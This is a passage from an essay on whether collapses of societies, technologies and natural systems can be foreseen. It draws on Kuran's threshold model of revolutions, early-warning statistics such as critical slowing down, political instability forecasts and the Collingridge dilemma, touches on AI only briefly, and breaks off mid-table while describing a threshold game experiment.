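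Feynman partly tested this objection. The main engines had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, so he asked whether an equally detailed investigation would find the same problems in them as in the boosters. He found that it did, which shows that an outsider can discover slipping standards in a part that has not failed. He also reported that a new design might have solved the cracking in the engines' blades.

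Yet no main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, possibly because of timely repairs. Someone who had treated slipping standards as a forecast of disaster would have been right about the boosters but wrong about the engines. Slipping standards are better evidence that an organisation no longer knows its safety margin than that the margin has gone. That alone is a good reason to inspect, since an inspection usually costs much less than an accident.

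### Kuran's ten people

Public opinion is harder to inspect than an O-ring because people can hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran thinks this is why revolutions so often surprise even those with the most to lose. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) describes how the CIA judged Iran an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled. Eight months before the end, the Empress asked, "For heaven's sake, who is this Khomeini?" Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, also had doubts in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

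Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they express in front of others. He calls it preference falsification when the two differ. In his model, people choose a public position by weighing their reputation against the discomfort of lying. They ignore the effect of their choice on who governs, since one person hardly affects that. Someone backs the opposition when

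F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here S is the share of society that publicly backs the opposition, and x is how strongly the person privately prefers it, from 0 to 1. F and f are the rewards for being known to support the opposition and the government, respectively, and each grows with that side's public support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so at some point the person switches to the opposition. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) had described a similar switching point for riots, using "threshold" for the share of a group that must join before a given person will.

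*Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on 1989, illustrates the idea with a society of ten people. Each number below is the percentage of the population that must be protesting before one of them joins.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold after | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

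With the original thresholds, person 1 protests alone. Nobody else will join until the protest reaches 20%, so it stays at 10%.

Now suppose an official insults person 2, whose threshold drops from 20% to 10%. Person 2 joins person 1, which brings the protest to 20%. That is enough for person 3, who raises it to 30%, which is enough for person 4. The next five people join in the same way. Person 10 stays at home because their threshold is 100%, which the protest can't reach without them. The protest has grown from 10% to 90% because one person became slightly less afraid or angrier.

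The government's safety margin at the start was 10 percentage points, the gap between the size of the protest and person 2's threshold. That threshold could have fallen from 20% to 11% over several years with no visible change, because one person would still have been protesting and nine would still have been silent.

Knowing the average level of discontent would not have solved the problem, because the average threshold fell only from 47% to 46%. If person 9's threshold had risen from 80% to 90% at the same time, the average would not have changed, and the protest would still have spread to 80%. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on sudden shifts, makes the same point about threshold models in general. In a third society, where person 1 has a threshold of 0 and everyone else has one of 20%, the average is only 18%, yet the protest stays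 at 10%.

A mistaken belief can also start the process. If a false rumour led people to believe that the original protest was at 20%, persons 2 and 3 would join, making it 30%, and others would follow until it reached 90%. The protest would not shrink once people learned that the rumour was false, because by then 90% really would be protesting. With the same ten thresholds, protest can settle at either 10% or 90%, much as a lake can be clear or turbid.

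### Could a better poll have found the danger?

A truly secret poll could show how many people privately dislike their government. Finding out when they would act on that dislike is harder, because a person's threshold for acting also depends on fear, pride and whom they see in the street. People may not know their own threshold until they reach it. Sunstein, an American legal scholar who has written about Kuran's work, says it can be impossible to know what people think or what would lead them to reveal it.

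In the ten-person example, a poll would have to detect a difference of 10 points in one person's answer. Chance may matter even if researchers know how thresholds are distributed in a population. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) shows that one person can occasionally set off a large cascade even when the average prediction is that none will occur. Such a cascade may be extremely unlikely, because it requires the recruits to have an unusually favourable set of thresholds. An observer could at most know the probability that one will happen.

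Governments that conduct honest polls also have a reason to hide the results, because people who learn how many others agree with them may become bolder. According to a source cited in *Now out of Never* (1991), every issue of Communist Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion included a reminder to researchers that it was not meant for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

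### Eastern Europe in 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe had held power for about forty years, and most of them lost it within a few months in 1989. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes how each revolt encouraged the next. Marches in Hungary that spring pushed a reformist government into negotiations. In the summer, the trade union movement Solidarity won a stunning victory in Poland's elections. In East Germany, demonstrations grew through the autumn until the government opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November. Students in Prague began protesting just over a week later, and by the end of the month they and others had forced the end of one-party rule.

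The demonstrations in Leipzig grew much like the protest in Kuran's example. By common estimates, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October, despite fears that the police would shoot, and about 300,000 marched two weeks later. Each march that ended without bloodshed made the next one look safer. People may also have learned something new about their neighbours from each march. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises the work of the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who studied five cycles of East German protest and concluded that people learned from the turnout and changed their beliefs about the regime.

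Once the marches had begun, anyone could see that the East German government was in trouble, but the Berlin Wall opened only a month after the first huge march in Leipzig. A government that needs even a few months to respond could do little with a month's warning.

Early in 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share who expected it may have been lower, because people tend to overestimate how well they foresaw something once they know it happened.

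### The people who did foresee it

Some writers had predicted trouble for communism. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. The Czech playwright Václav Havel argued in 1978 that the communist system rested on people's willingness to live within a lie, which made it more fragile than it looked. In the 1980s the American sociologist Randall Collins predicted that the Soviet empire would break up because it was overextended. He later defended his forecast in a symposium on prediction to which Kuran also contributed.

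These forecasts are a serious objection to any claim that nobody could have known communism was vulnerable. But they were much less accurate about how and when it would fall. Amalrik expected a war with China to bring down the Soviet Union, and Collins was thinking in decades. Havel understood the mechanism as well as anyone. Yet in 1988, the year before he became president of Czechoslovakia, he wrote that a new opposition movement there might soon become part of national life, bear fruit only in the distant future, or be crushed.

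All this is compatible with Kuran's model. An observer can know that people are hiding their opinions, and therefore that a sudden collapse is possible, without knowing when it will come. Judging how much skill was involved would require counting all similar forecasts, including those about governments that survived.

Foreign observers could also see part of the margin. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Prague Spring in 1968, so East Europeans had good reason to expect them to intervene again. As the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made clear he would not send them, protest became less dangerous across the region at once. Observers could follow his speeches, although they could not be sure that he meant what he said or would stay in power.

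Other scholars doubt that hidden opinions were the main cause. Kopstein (1996), in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, argues that workers' everyday resistance wore down the state over four decades. Economists could in principle have measured some of that decline. Both explanations can be true, since a state may weaken slowly for reasons that show up in its economy and still fall suddenly because its citizens have been hiding their opinions.

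A harder problem for Kuran's model is that thresholds can't be observed, so after the fact it can explain both a revolution and decades of calm. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014), which extends this kind of model to several countries that influence one another, acknowledges how difficult the model is to validate with real data. Kuran did at least publish his theory in *Sparks and prairie fires* in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, but the paper discussed France, Russia and Iran and made no forecast about Eastern Europe.

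He did predict that once a regime fell, people would reveal grievances they had hidden for years, so almost any theory would find support and the revolution would come to look inevitable. The New York Review of Books later found that every group had its favourite cause of 1989. Poles and Catholics credited the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians credited the Hungarian reformers who opened the border. The list might have been just as long if 1989 simply had many causes. But many of the complaints on such a list became public only once complaining was safe, which limits its use for judging whether another government is about to fall.

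## Instruments for detecting an approaching collapse

People may not voice their complaints until after a government has fallen, so some researchers have looked for signs of weakness that don't depend on what people admit, such as how long a society takes to recover from a bad year. Others have built models from national statistics or studied what investors pay for government bonds.

These instruments provide different kinds of information. A government can use a ranking of countries by vulnerability to decide where to look first, though every country on the list could still be safe. With a probability of collapse, it can weigh the cost of precautions against the expected harm. It needs at least a rough date of collapse to calculate a time margin.

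### Slow recovery

Near many thresholds, the sides of the basin in the ecologists' picture flatten, so the system takes longer to return to the bottom after a push, which is called critical slowing down. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that it occurs in every continuous model approaching a fold bifurcation, the kind of threshold at which the bottom of the basin and its rim meet and disappear. An observer can therefore look for critical slowing down without knowing what is weakening the system.

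The direct test for an approaching collapse is to give the system a small push and time its recovery. Engineers similarly put a light load on a bridge to learn about its strength. Nobody can run this test on a whole society, but weather, price changes and quarrels push it all the time, and the effects may show up in its records.

In the simplest model, each year's deviation from normal is a fraction α of the last one, plus noise:

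deviation next year = α × deviation this year + noise.

If the noise has variance σ², the variance V of the deviations settles at the level where V = α²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − α²).

| α | Share of a shock left after 5 years | Variance, as a multiple of the noise's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10.3 |

As α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the deviations quadruples even though the shocks are no larger. α is also the correlation between one year's deviation and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation. Both autocorrelation and variance should therefore rise as a system approaches this kind of threshold. Variance is the weaker sign because it also rises when the shocks get bigger.

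Experimenters have observed critical slowing down in lasers and nerve cells. In one study, climate researchers found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt shifts they examined from the distant past. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) reviewed two decades of such work in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* and found that most of the warning signs performed well in most case studies.

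### Stone Age farmers and Pueblo builders

Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for the two symptoms in Neolithic Europe, between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. Farming had set off population booms there, many of which ended in busts. The team estimated population changes from radiocarbon dates at archaeological sites, reasoning that more people leave more remains. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions, according to the University of Maryland's *New research uncovers warning signs for Neolithic population collapse* (2016).

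If each region's autocorrelation had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of the nine regions would have shown a rise about 9% of the time. A simultaneous rise in variance makes chance a less likely explanation, but only slightly if variance and autocorrelation tend to move together.

The data are also blurred, because a radiocarbon date is a range of probable years, often many decades wide, and Downey's team added these ranges together to estimate population. Blurring makes neighbouring years look alike, which can raise autocorrelation by itself. The team simulated this effect, as well as uneven digging and the decay of older remains, and concluded that these factors were unlikely to explain the pattern.

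In the area around Paris, the population grew fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years and then crashed 6,225 years ago. According to IFLScience, warning signs appeared 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, roughly 575 and 75 years before the crash. Someone who saw the earlier sign could not have told whether to expect trouble in that century or five centuries later.

The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest left a much more precise record, because archaeologists can often date the wooden beams in Pueblo buildings to the year the tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly counts of trees felled between about AD 500 and 1300. In that time, construction boomed and collapsed repeatedly, and after most of the collapses people changed how and where they lived. The researchers removed the slow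 trend from each boom and calculated the autocorrelation of what remained in a moving window, usually 60 years long.

Autocorrelation and variance both rose before four of the five collapses. Scheffer's team made 1,000 randomised versions of each record with the same overall rhythm, and estimated from these that a set of trends this strong would arise by chance about once in 260 tries. Drought does not explain the pattern well, because maize harvests failed in every period, often without a collapse. The researchers think growing villages, inequality and violence made people less attached to the existing order, so unrest took longer to fade after each bad year.

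The exception was the most drastic of the five. In the late 1200s, the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region. In the preceding decades, growing conditions for maize had improved, and the trends in autocorrelation and variance were erratic. Because the period was short, the analysis used a window of only 20 years, so a signal may have been present but hard to detect. Scheffer and colleagues think it more likely that outside pressures, including a severe turn in the climate, ended the period. If they are right, the method worked for collapses with internal causes but missed this one because its causes were external.

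Tree felling only indirectly measures what people thought of their society. In most of these cases, people also gave up one way of life and started another, which would not necessarily count as a collapse under a definition based on basic functions such as food and shelter.

### What the ancient cases leave out

Both studies examined periods that archaeologists already knew had ended in collapse. In the Pueblo study, the researchers also chose the start date of each collapse by looking at the curve. Like accident reports that find drift, such studies can't show how often the same signs appear when no disaster follows.

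Choosing cases in this way can even create false warning signs. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations whose stability never changed. A few collapsed by chance, and when they examined only those, they found apparent warning signs more often than they should have, because a long run of bad luck looks much like slow recovery.

The method also needs a lot of data. By the usual statistical approximation, telling an α of 0.5 from an α of 0.6 takes more than 500 readings in each of the two periods being compared, or more than a thousand years of yearly data. More frequent readings help only if the system recovers quickly. If a society's deviations shrink by 10% a year, weekly readings will show an α of about 0.998, and the record will still contain very few complete recoveries.

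Infrequent readings cause the opposite problem, because α depends on the gap between them. *Time scale of resilience loss* points out that researchers usually calculate the correlation between adjacent observations, which could be a second or a century apart. A society with an α of 0.9 in yearly readings has an α of only 0.35 in readings taken once a decade, so its slow recovery would be easy to overlook in a ten-yearly census.

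Record-keeping tends to change during a technological transition. If half the variation in an old series is measurement error, a true α of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. If better instruments later remove the error, the measured α will double to 0.8, and an analyst could mistake the improvement in measurement for a loss of stability. Any country that replaces paper forms with digital records runs this risk.

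Critical slowing down may also not show up in the variable being measured. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a model with friction in which the autocorrelation of a system's position approaches 1 near the threshold, as the theory predicts, but the autocorrelation of its speed does not. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tested the standard signs on a model of cloud cover that does tip. Autocorrelation did not rise in any of the model's five variables, and variance rose in only one. The number of protesters could be an equally poor variable to measure where people hide their opposition to a government.

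Financial markets produce the long, frequent records that the method requires, yet the results there are mixed. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that prices became more variable before crashes but did not recover more slowly. Lasting signals are also hard to find in markets because, as Scheffer and colleagues note in their 2009 review, traders who discover a pattern profit from it until it disappears.

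### Sudden shocks and rapid change

Critical slowing down warns of a basin that is gradually becoming shallower. A large enough shock, in the extreme case an asteroid strike, can knock a system out of even a deep basin, and there may be nothing to detect beforehand. Often the two causes combine, because a smaller shock is enough when the basin is shallow. Slow recovery can then show that a society has become more vulnerable to shocks, but not when one will arrive.

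A system can also fail because conditions change too fast for it to keep up, which researchers call rate-induced tipping. Suppose new technology keeps moving the point at which a society's laws, skills and habits would suit its circumstances. The society closes 10% of the gap each year and fails if the gap exceeds 15 units. If the point moves 1 unit a year, the gap settles at 10 units and the society can survive indefinitely. If the point moves 2 units a year, the gap heads for 20 units and, starting from zero, passes 15 in the fourteenth year.

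The basin in this example never changes shape, so the society recovers from shocks at the same rate throughout, α stays at 0.9, and the standard test detects nothing. In many real systems the sides do flatten near the rim, and Dakos and colleagues accept that rate-induced tipping could also show early warnings. But a society already close to the rim when recovery slows would have little time to act, and a test that uses a window of several decades would detect the slowing too late.

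This limitation matters more than the others for a technological transition, because a transition differs from ordinary change in its speed. Rapid change also makes it more useful to measure the gap itself. An analyst who knew how fast institutions were adapting and how fast they needed to adapt could foresee the trouble in the example from the first year, without any statistics on fluctuations. But neither speed has an agreed unit, and neither does the gap between AI capability and control.

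### Dating the collapse of an Atlantic current

Climate scientists have gone beyond detecting lost stability to predicting the date of a collapse. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen forecast that the circulation would tip around the middle of this century. They estimated how a simple model of a fold bifurcation must change over time to match past sea temperatures, then extrapolated that change.

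Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, first tested the method behind the Atlantic forecast and two others on 10,000 simulated records of a system that has no threshold and so can never tip. The Atlantic method produced a tipping date every time. A method that extrapolated autocorrelation produced one in about three quarters of cases, and the third, which allowed for changes in the noise, did so in about half. When stability is constant, its estimated trend will point downwards half the time by chance, and any downward trend reaches zero if extended far enough.

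They then applied the forecasters' method to real temperatures. Direct measurements of the current do not go back far enough, so researchers infer its strength from sea surface temperature. With one dataset, the estimated tipping date fell in the 2000s. With another it fell in the 3000s, and with a different temperature index it moved beyond the year 4700. For some versions of a third dataset, the current never tipped in almost a quarter of the estimates.

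The datasets differ partly because ships took few measurements in the 19th century and scientists have to fill the gaps. One way of filling them makes the early temperatures look too steady. Variance then appears to rise as measurements become more frequent, and the detection method registers this as a sign of approaching collapse.

Predicting the date of a collapse also requires an assumption about future stress. All three methods assume that stress will keep rising in a straight line. For carbon dioxide, this would happen only in a scenario with no climate policy and rapidly growing fossil fuel use. If governments cut emissions because of the forecast, they would make the assumption false.

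Ben-Yami and colleagues still find a significant loss of stability in the current across different datasets and temperature indices, so they don't conclude that it is safe. Detecting that loss means only that the current is less stable than it was. Predicting a collapse date also requires that a threshold exists, that the model describes the approach to it correctly and that past trends continue. The loss of stability remains detectable despite the uncertainty in the data, but the same uncertainty makes the estimated date range from 2050 to infinity.

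Critical slowing down can't be expected to date a society's collapse if it gives no better estimate than this for a current that obeys known physics and has temperature records going back to the 19th century. A more realistic use is to rank similar cases. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) suggest comparing individual patients, coral reefs or markets by how close each is to a threshold. The same comparison might work for towns or power grids, which are numerous and have records of past disturbances.

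### Ranking countries by risk

Political scientists start differently, because civil wars and coups are common enough to compare. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US government since 1994, built the best-known model. Jack Goldstone and seven colleagues published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. By instability they meant civil wars, genocides, sudden moves away from democracy and breakdowns of government.

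They compared countries where instability began between 1955 and 2003 with countries in the same region and year that stayed stable. They looked at conditions two years before each outbreak and found that four facts about a country were enough to sort the cases with more than 80% accuracy:

- what kind of political system it had
- how high its infant mortality was
- whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts
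- whether the state discriminated against a minority

The political system mattered most. Full democracies and full autocracies were relatively stable. The most dangerous combination was partial democracy with factionalism, in which rival groups fight for control of the state and refuse to compromise. The odds of instability in such countries were more than 30 times those in full autocracies. Goldstone's team also tested the model's forecasts by fitting it to earlier years and applying it to 1995–2004. More than 80% of the new outbreaks occurred in the 20% of countries that the model rated most vulnerable.

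This is a useful ranking, but turning it into a probability takes another step because the researchers deliberately studied far more unstable cases than occur in an ordinary year. Gary King and Langche Zeng found in 2001 that errors in the task force's earlier work had made its probabilities too high. If instability were to begin in 2 of 160 countries, and the model correctly classified 80% of both the unstable and the stable countries, it would flag about 33. Each of those would have roughly a 5% chance of instability, compared with 0.3% for the rest. The model doesn't indicate when instability will begin, because infant mortality and political systems usually change slowly and much the same countries stay near the top for years.

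Part of its accuracy may also be circular. James Vreeland showed in 2008 that the dataset behind many such measures of political systems counts some political violence as a feature of the system. A model that uses these measures may partly be detecting conflicts that have already begun.

In *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues tested the model on other periods. It was most accurate for 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone's team had used to test it, and did relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies that the model had rated fairly safe, explained only part of the decline. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model fitted to past data is therefore likely to lose accuracy when a new technology changes how people organise, protest and govern.

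### Turchin's forecast for 2020

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Peter Turchin, who began his career as an ecologist, warned that the next decade was likely to bring growing political instability in the United States and Western Europe. He pointed to stagnating wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, rising public debt and a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees.

The reasoning comes from structural-demographic theory, which Goldstone had developed to explain early modern revolutions. When labour is plentiful, wages fall behind and ordinary people become easier to mobilise. Employers and landowners grow richer, so more people compete for a limited number of elite positions, and some of the losers turn against the system. Meanwhile, the state runs short of money and trust. Turchin later combined these pressures in a single index:

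political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

Because the index is the product of three factors, moderate increases in all of them raise it sharply. If each factor rises by half, the stress is about 3.4 times as high. However, the index has no known threshold, so it can show that pressure is higher than it was in 1960, but not how much pressure the country can bear.

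Turchin based the date partly on a second pattern. Political violence in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so he expected another peak around 2020. Three peaks give only two intervals, and there was no peak around 1820, so the regularity could easily be a coincidence.

In a 2020 retrospective assessment in *PLOS ONE*, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply over the previous decade in the United States, Britain and several other large Western European countries. That summer, millions of Americans protested against the murder of George Floyd, and the following January a crowd stormed the Capitol to keep Donald Trump in office after he lost the election.

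Turchin's forecast deserves credit because he published it in advance, named a decade and got the direction right when many commentators did not expect trouble. It is weaker as a test of his theory, because he helped to grade it and had not stated a probability or how much unrest would count as success. Protest also increased in the 2010s in places as different as Egypt, Chile and Hong Kong, so another cause common to them all, such as social media, may have contributed. The assessment covered only places where unrest grew. A better test would compare countries where the index was high with countries where it was low.

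*Nature* reported in 2012 that most academic historians were deeply sceptical of Peter Turchin's approach because they see history as a mixture of chance, personal failings and unique situations. His forecast of unrest around 2020 is compatible with much of that view, because in his theory the trigger is a matter of chance. The theory could not have predicted a pandemic or a particular killing by the police. Unrest is also a long way from collapse. In 2020 the United States had large protests and a disputed election, but its supermarkets still functioned.

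### Bond prices before July 1914

Investors who lend to governments have a strong reason to notice danger, since a war or revolution can cost them their money. In a 2006 article on political risk and the international bond market, the historian Niall Ferguson examined the London prices of bonds issued by the great powers between 1848 and 1914. If investors had seen the First World War coming, they should have paid less for these bonds as the danger grew.

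Bond prices gave little warning of the First World War. Political crises had moved them strongly until about 1880, but their effect then weakened. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 caused little reaction, and prices fell sharply only in the last days of July, after Austria-Hungary had sent Serbia its ultimatum. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and did not reopen until January 1915.

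A bond's price depends on both how likely investors think a disaster is and how much they expect to lose if it happens, so the probability can't be inferred from the price alone. Suppose investors think a war would cut a bond's value by 20%. If they raise their estimate of the chance of war from 1% to 10%, the price should fall by 1.8%. The effect of a tenfold increase in perceived danger could be hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary movement in interest rates. Prices also don't show when investors expect a disaster, though comparing bonds that mature at different times can provide a hint.

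Ferguson's evidence suggests that investors were complacent. Europe had come through crises over Morocco and the Balkans without a general war, and each peaceful ending gave investors another reason to ignore the next crisis. But one war can't show that they mispriced the risk. If there was a 5% chance of a great war in the summer of 1914, investors who estimated 5% were right, even though they lost money when war came.

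Investors also had little to gain from preparing for the worst. Someone who had correctly bet on war would have found the exchange shut for five months. Investors have even less to gain from correctly predicting a disaster that would destroy the market itself, so calm prices are poor evidence that a collapse is unlikely.

### Cables from Kabul and Tehran

After a disaster that surprised a government, investigators almost always find warnings in its files, and the usual conclusion is that officials ignored them. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested this conclusion for two events of 1979, the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They used about 14,200 cables on Afghanistan and 31,300 on Iran, starting in 1973, from the same State Department archive that Risi and colleagues had searched for historic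 events.

A language model converted each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar lists. The researchers then looked for single cables that differed sharply from others sent within the same 90 days, and for changes in the whole stream, such as a sudden shift from one month to the next in what the average cable was about. They used the quiet years from 1973 to the middle of the decade for comparison. Neither archaeological study had a comparison period.

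Unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period and did not become more frequent before the two crises. Some from the last year or so look like warnings now, including a 1978 report that Khomeini was getting weapons from Libya. But others from 1973 and 1976 described student protests in Iran that led to nothing at the time. One of the strongest outliers in the Afghan files was about dried apricots, and several of the unusual Afghan cables from 1979 were optimistic about Soviet intentions.

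Changes in the whole stream were a little more informative. Reports on Afghanistan shifted around the start of 1977 and again about a year later, with more shifts as 1979 approached. The Iranian cables began to shift noticeably in late 1977, more than a year before the Shah left. None of these shifts was exceptionally large compared with earlier fluctuations, so an analyst in 1977 would have had little reason to treat them as special.

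The instrument flags change but does not rank countries or give a probability or a date, and Kern and colleagues write that it has no predictive value. They ran no formal statistical tests because nobody can say exactly when a period of success ended and one of failure began. The results also depend on settings that the researchers had to choose, and the cables leave out military and secret intelligence. The study covers only two countries, so it can't establish how often warnings exist before a crisis, but it does undermine the claim that they always stand out.

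In Iran, people in the country eventually judged the situation better than any count of unusual messages did. In May 1977 the State Department thought the Shah was stronger than at any other time in his reign. On 9 November 1978 the American ambassador, William Sullivan, sent a telegram titled "Thinking the Unthinkable" that discussed what might follow the Shah's fall. Washington had not acted on the telegram when the Shah left the country ten weeks later.

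American analysts had seen Soviet involvement in Afghanistan growing but expected the growth to stay gradual. Moscow decided on a full invasion only in December 1979, the month it began, so no cable from earlier that year could have reported the decision.

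## Acting before the margin is known

Since no instrument can yet date a collapse, governments and companies have to decide what to do about new technologies without knowing how much room is left. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that the timing of evidence would usually work against them. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) contains the argument that now bears his name, the Collingridge dilemma:

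1. While a technology is new, people can still change or stop it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so.
2. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".
3. So people tend to have the power to control a technology before they have the knowledge, and the knowledge after they have lost much of the power.

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the loss of power to reshape a technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that an entrenched technology is easier to understand but much harder to reshape, because so much else depends on it.

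The car fits this argument well. When a British royal commission examined motor cars in 1905–06, one of the main complaints was the dust they raised on untarred roads, which local authorities could fix by tarring them. Nobody on the commission could have said much about smog, out-of-town shopping or carbon dioxide, and by the time these became serious, people had chosen their homes and jobs assuming they could drive.

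### Time, knowledge and power

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma: a technology has an early and a late stage, people can't foresee its consequences in the early stage, and somebody outside the laboratory, such as a government, could steer it if they did foresee them.

Leaded petrol does not fit the assumption that a technology's dangers become known only once it is hard to control. American companies began selling it in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, and in May 1925 public health scientists warned a government conference against putting a known poison into exhaust fumes. The product was two years old and its makers had suspended sales, so control would have been easy. But sales resumed in 1926, and the United States did not finish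 removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996.

In 1925 nobody had proved that exhaust fumes harmed the public, as Collingridge could have replied, but that was partly because of who did the research. Genus and Stirling describe how one authority on lead, Robert Kehoe, came to dominate the field in the 1930s, and how his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe, who worked for the lead industry, considered levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood harmless. American health authorities now follow up on children with more than 3.5 and recognise no safe level. For decades people thought they had a measured safety margin that did not exist.

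The assumption about time is also doubtful. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge did not define "early" and "late" very precisely. He pictured an innovation moving in a line from science to the market, but a technology can be at a late stage for some users and an early stage for everyone else. Many of the programmers METR tried to recruit in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, already refused to work without AI, while its effect on national productivity was still hard to detect. This is worse than the sequence Collingridge described, because those programmers came to depend on AI before anyone could measure its consequences.

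Liebert and Schmidt are more hopeful about early knowledge. They argue that much modern research has practical goals from the start, so people can debate its purposes before it has any consequences. For example, OpenAI announced in 2018 that it wanted to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and people could discuss whether that was a good idea without data on harm. But debating purposes would not have protected the ozone layer, because CFCs were meant to make refrigerators safer.

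### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge did not think better prediction would solve the dilemma. He followed Popper in expecting people to be wrong and in looking for ways to find and correct their errors. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they use his answer to it, which was to prefer decisions with the following features:

- **Corrigibility:** people can discover a mistake and put it right.
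- **Low control cost:** applying the remedy is cheap. Where nobody can estimate this cost in advance, Collingridge recommended the option with the lowest fixed costs, because less money is lost if the decision was wrong.
- **Insensitivity to error:** a mistake takes little time to correct and makes little difference to the final result.
- **Open options:** other technologies remain available, so people don't have to rely on one.

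Suppose a city expects to need ten more units of water supply. A dam would provide all ten for €800 million. Small treatment plants provide one unit each for €100 million, and the city can build them one at a time. If demand grows as forecast, the dam saves €200 million. If it grows half as much, the city needs only five small plants, and the dam costs €300 million more. The small plants therefore have the lower expected cost unless the forecast has more than a 60% chance of being right. The city can make this choice without knowing what demand will be, as long as it has a rough idea of how reliable such forecasts are.

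If the city builds the dam, it may never find out that the forecast was too high. Collingridge described this problem in electricity planning and called it the hedging circle. Planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers use the plentiful electricity, and the higher consumption seems to confirm the forecast.

Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Such projects can be cheap to run once they work, but slow and expensive to correct if they fail. He concluded that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

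This advice is useful to a society that does not know its safety margin. The society can't observe the threshold, but it can observe its response lag and work on shortening that instead. Each year it cuts from the lag adds a year to its time margin, wherever the threshold is.

Liebert and Schmidt object that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. A more specific weakness is that a decision can be easy to reverse even when its consequences are not. A company could have quickly stopped filling spray cans with CFCs, and each can was a tiny step. But the error went unnoticed for over forty years, and the gases already in the air will last for decades more. Small steps also add up. The managers behind the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster made the ship unsafe without ever making one large, irreversible decision.

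### Ten players and an unknown threshold

Even when people agree that a threshold exists, they have to share the cost of staying away from it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty about a threshold's location affects people's willingness to pay that cost. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game for real money in groups of ten.

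Each player started with €31, of which they could spend €11 on poker chips for the group. Every player could buy up to ten cheap chips for €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones for €1 each. Each chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. But if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Players first announced a target for the group and a personal pledge, neither binding, and then bought their chips once.

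With a threshold of 150, each player would end up with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and €16 if nobody bought any. In four of the five versions of the game, players knew only the threshold's range, and a computer picked the number afterwards.

| Where the threshold lay | Result for ten groups | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
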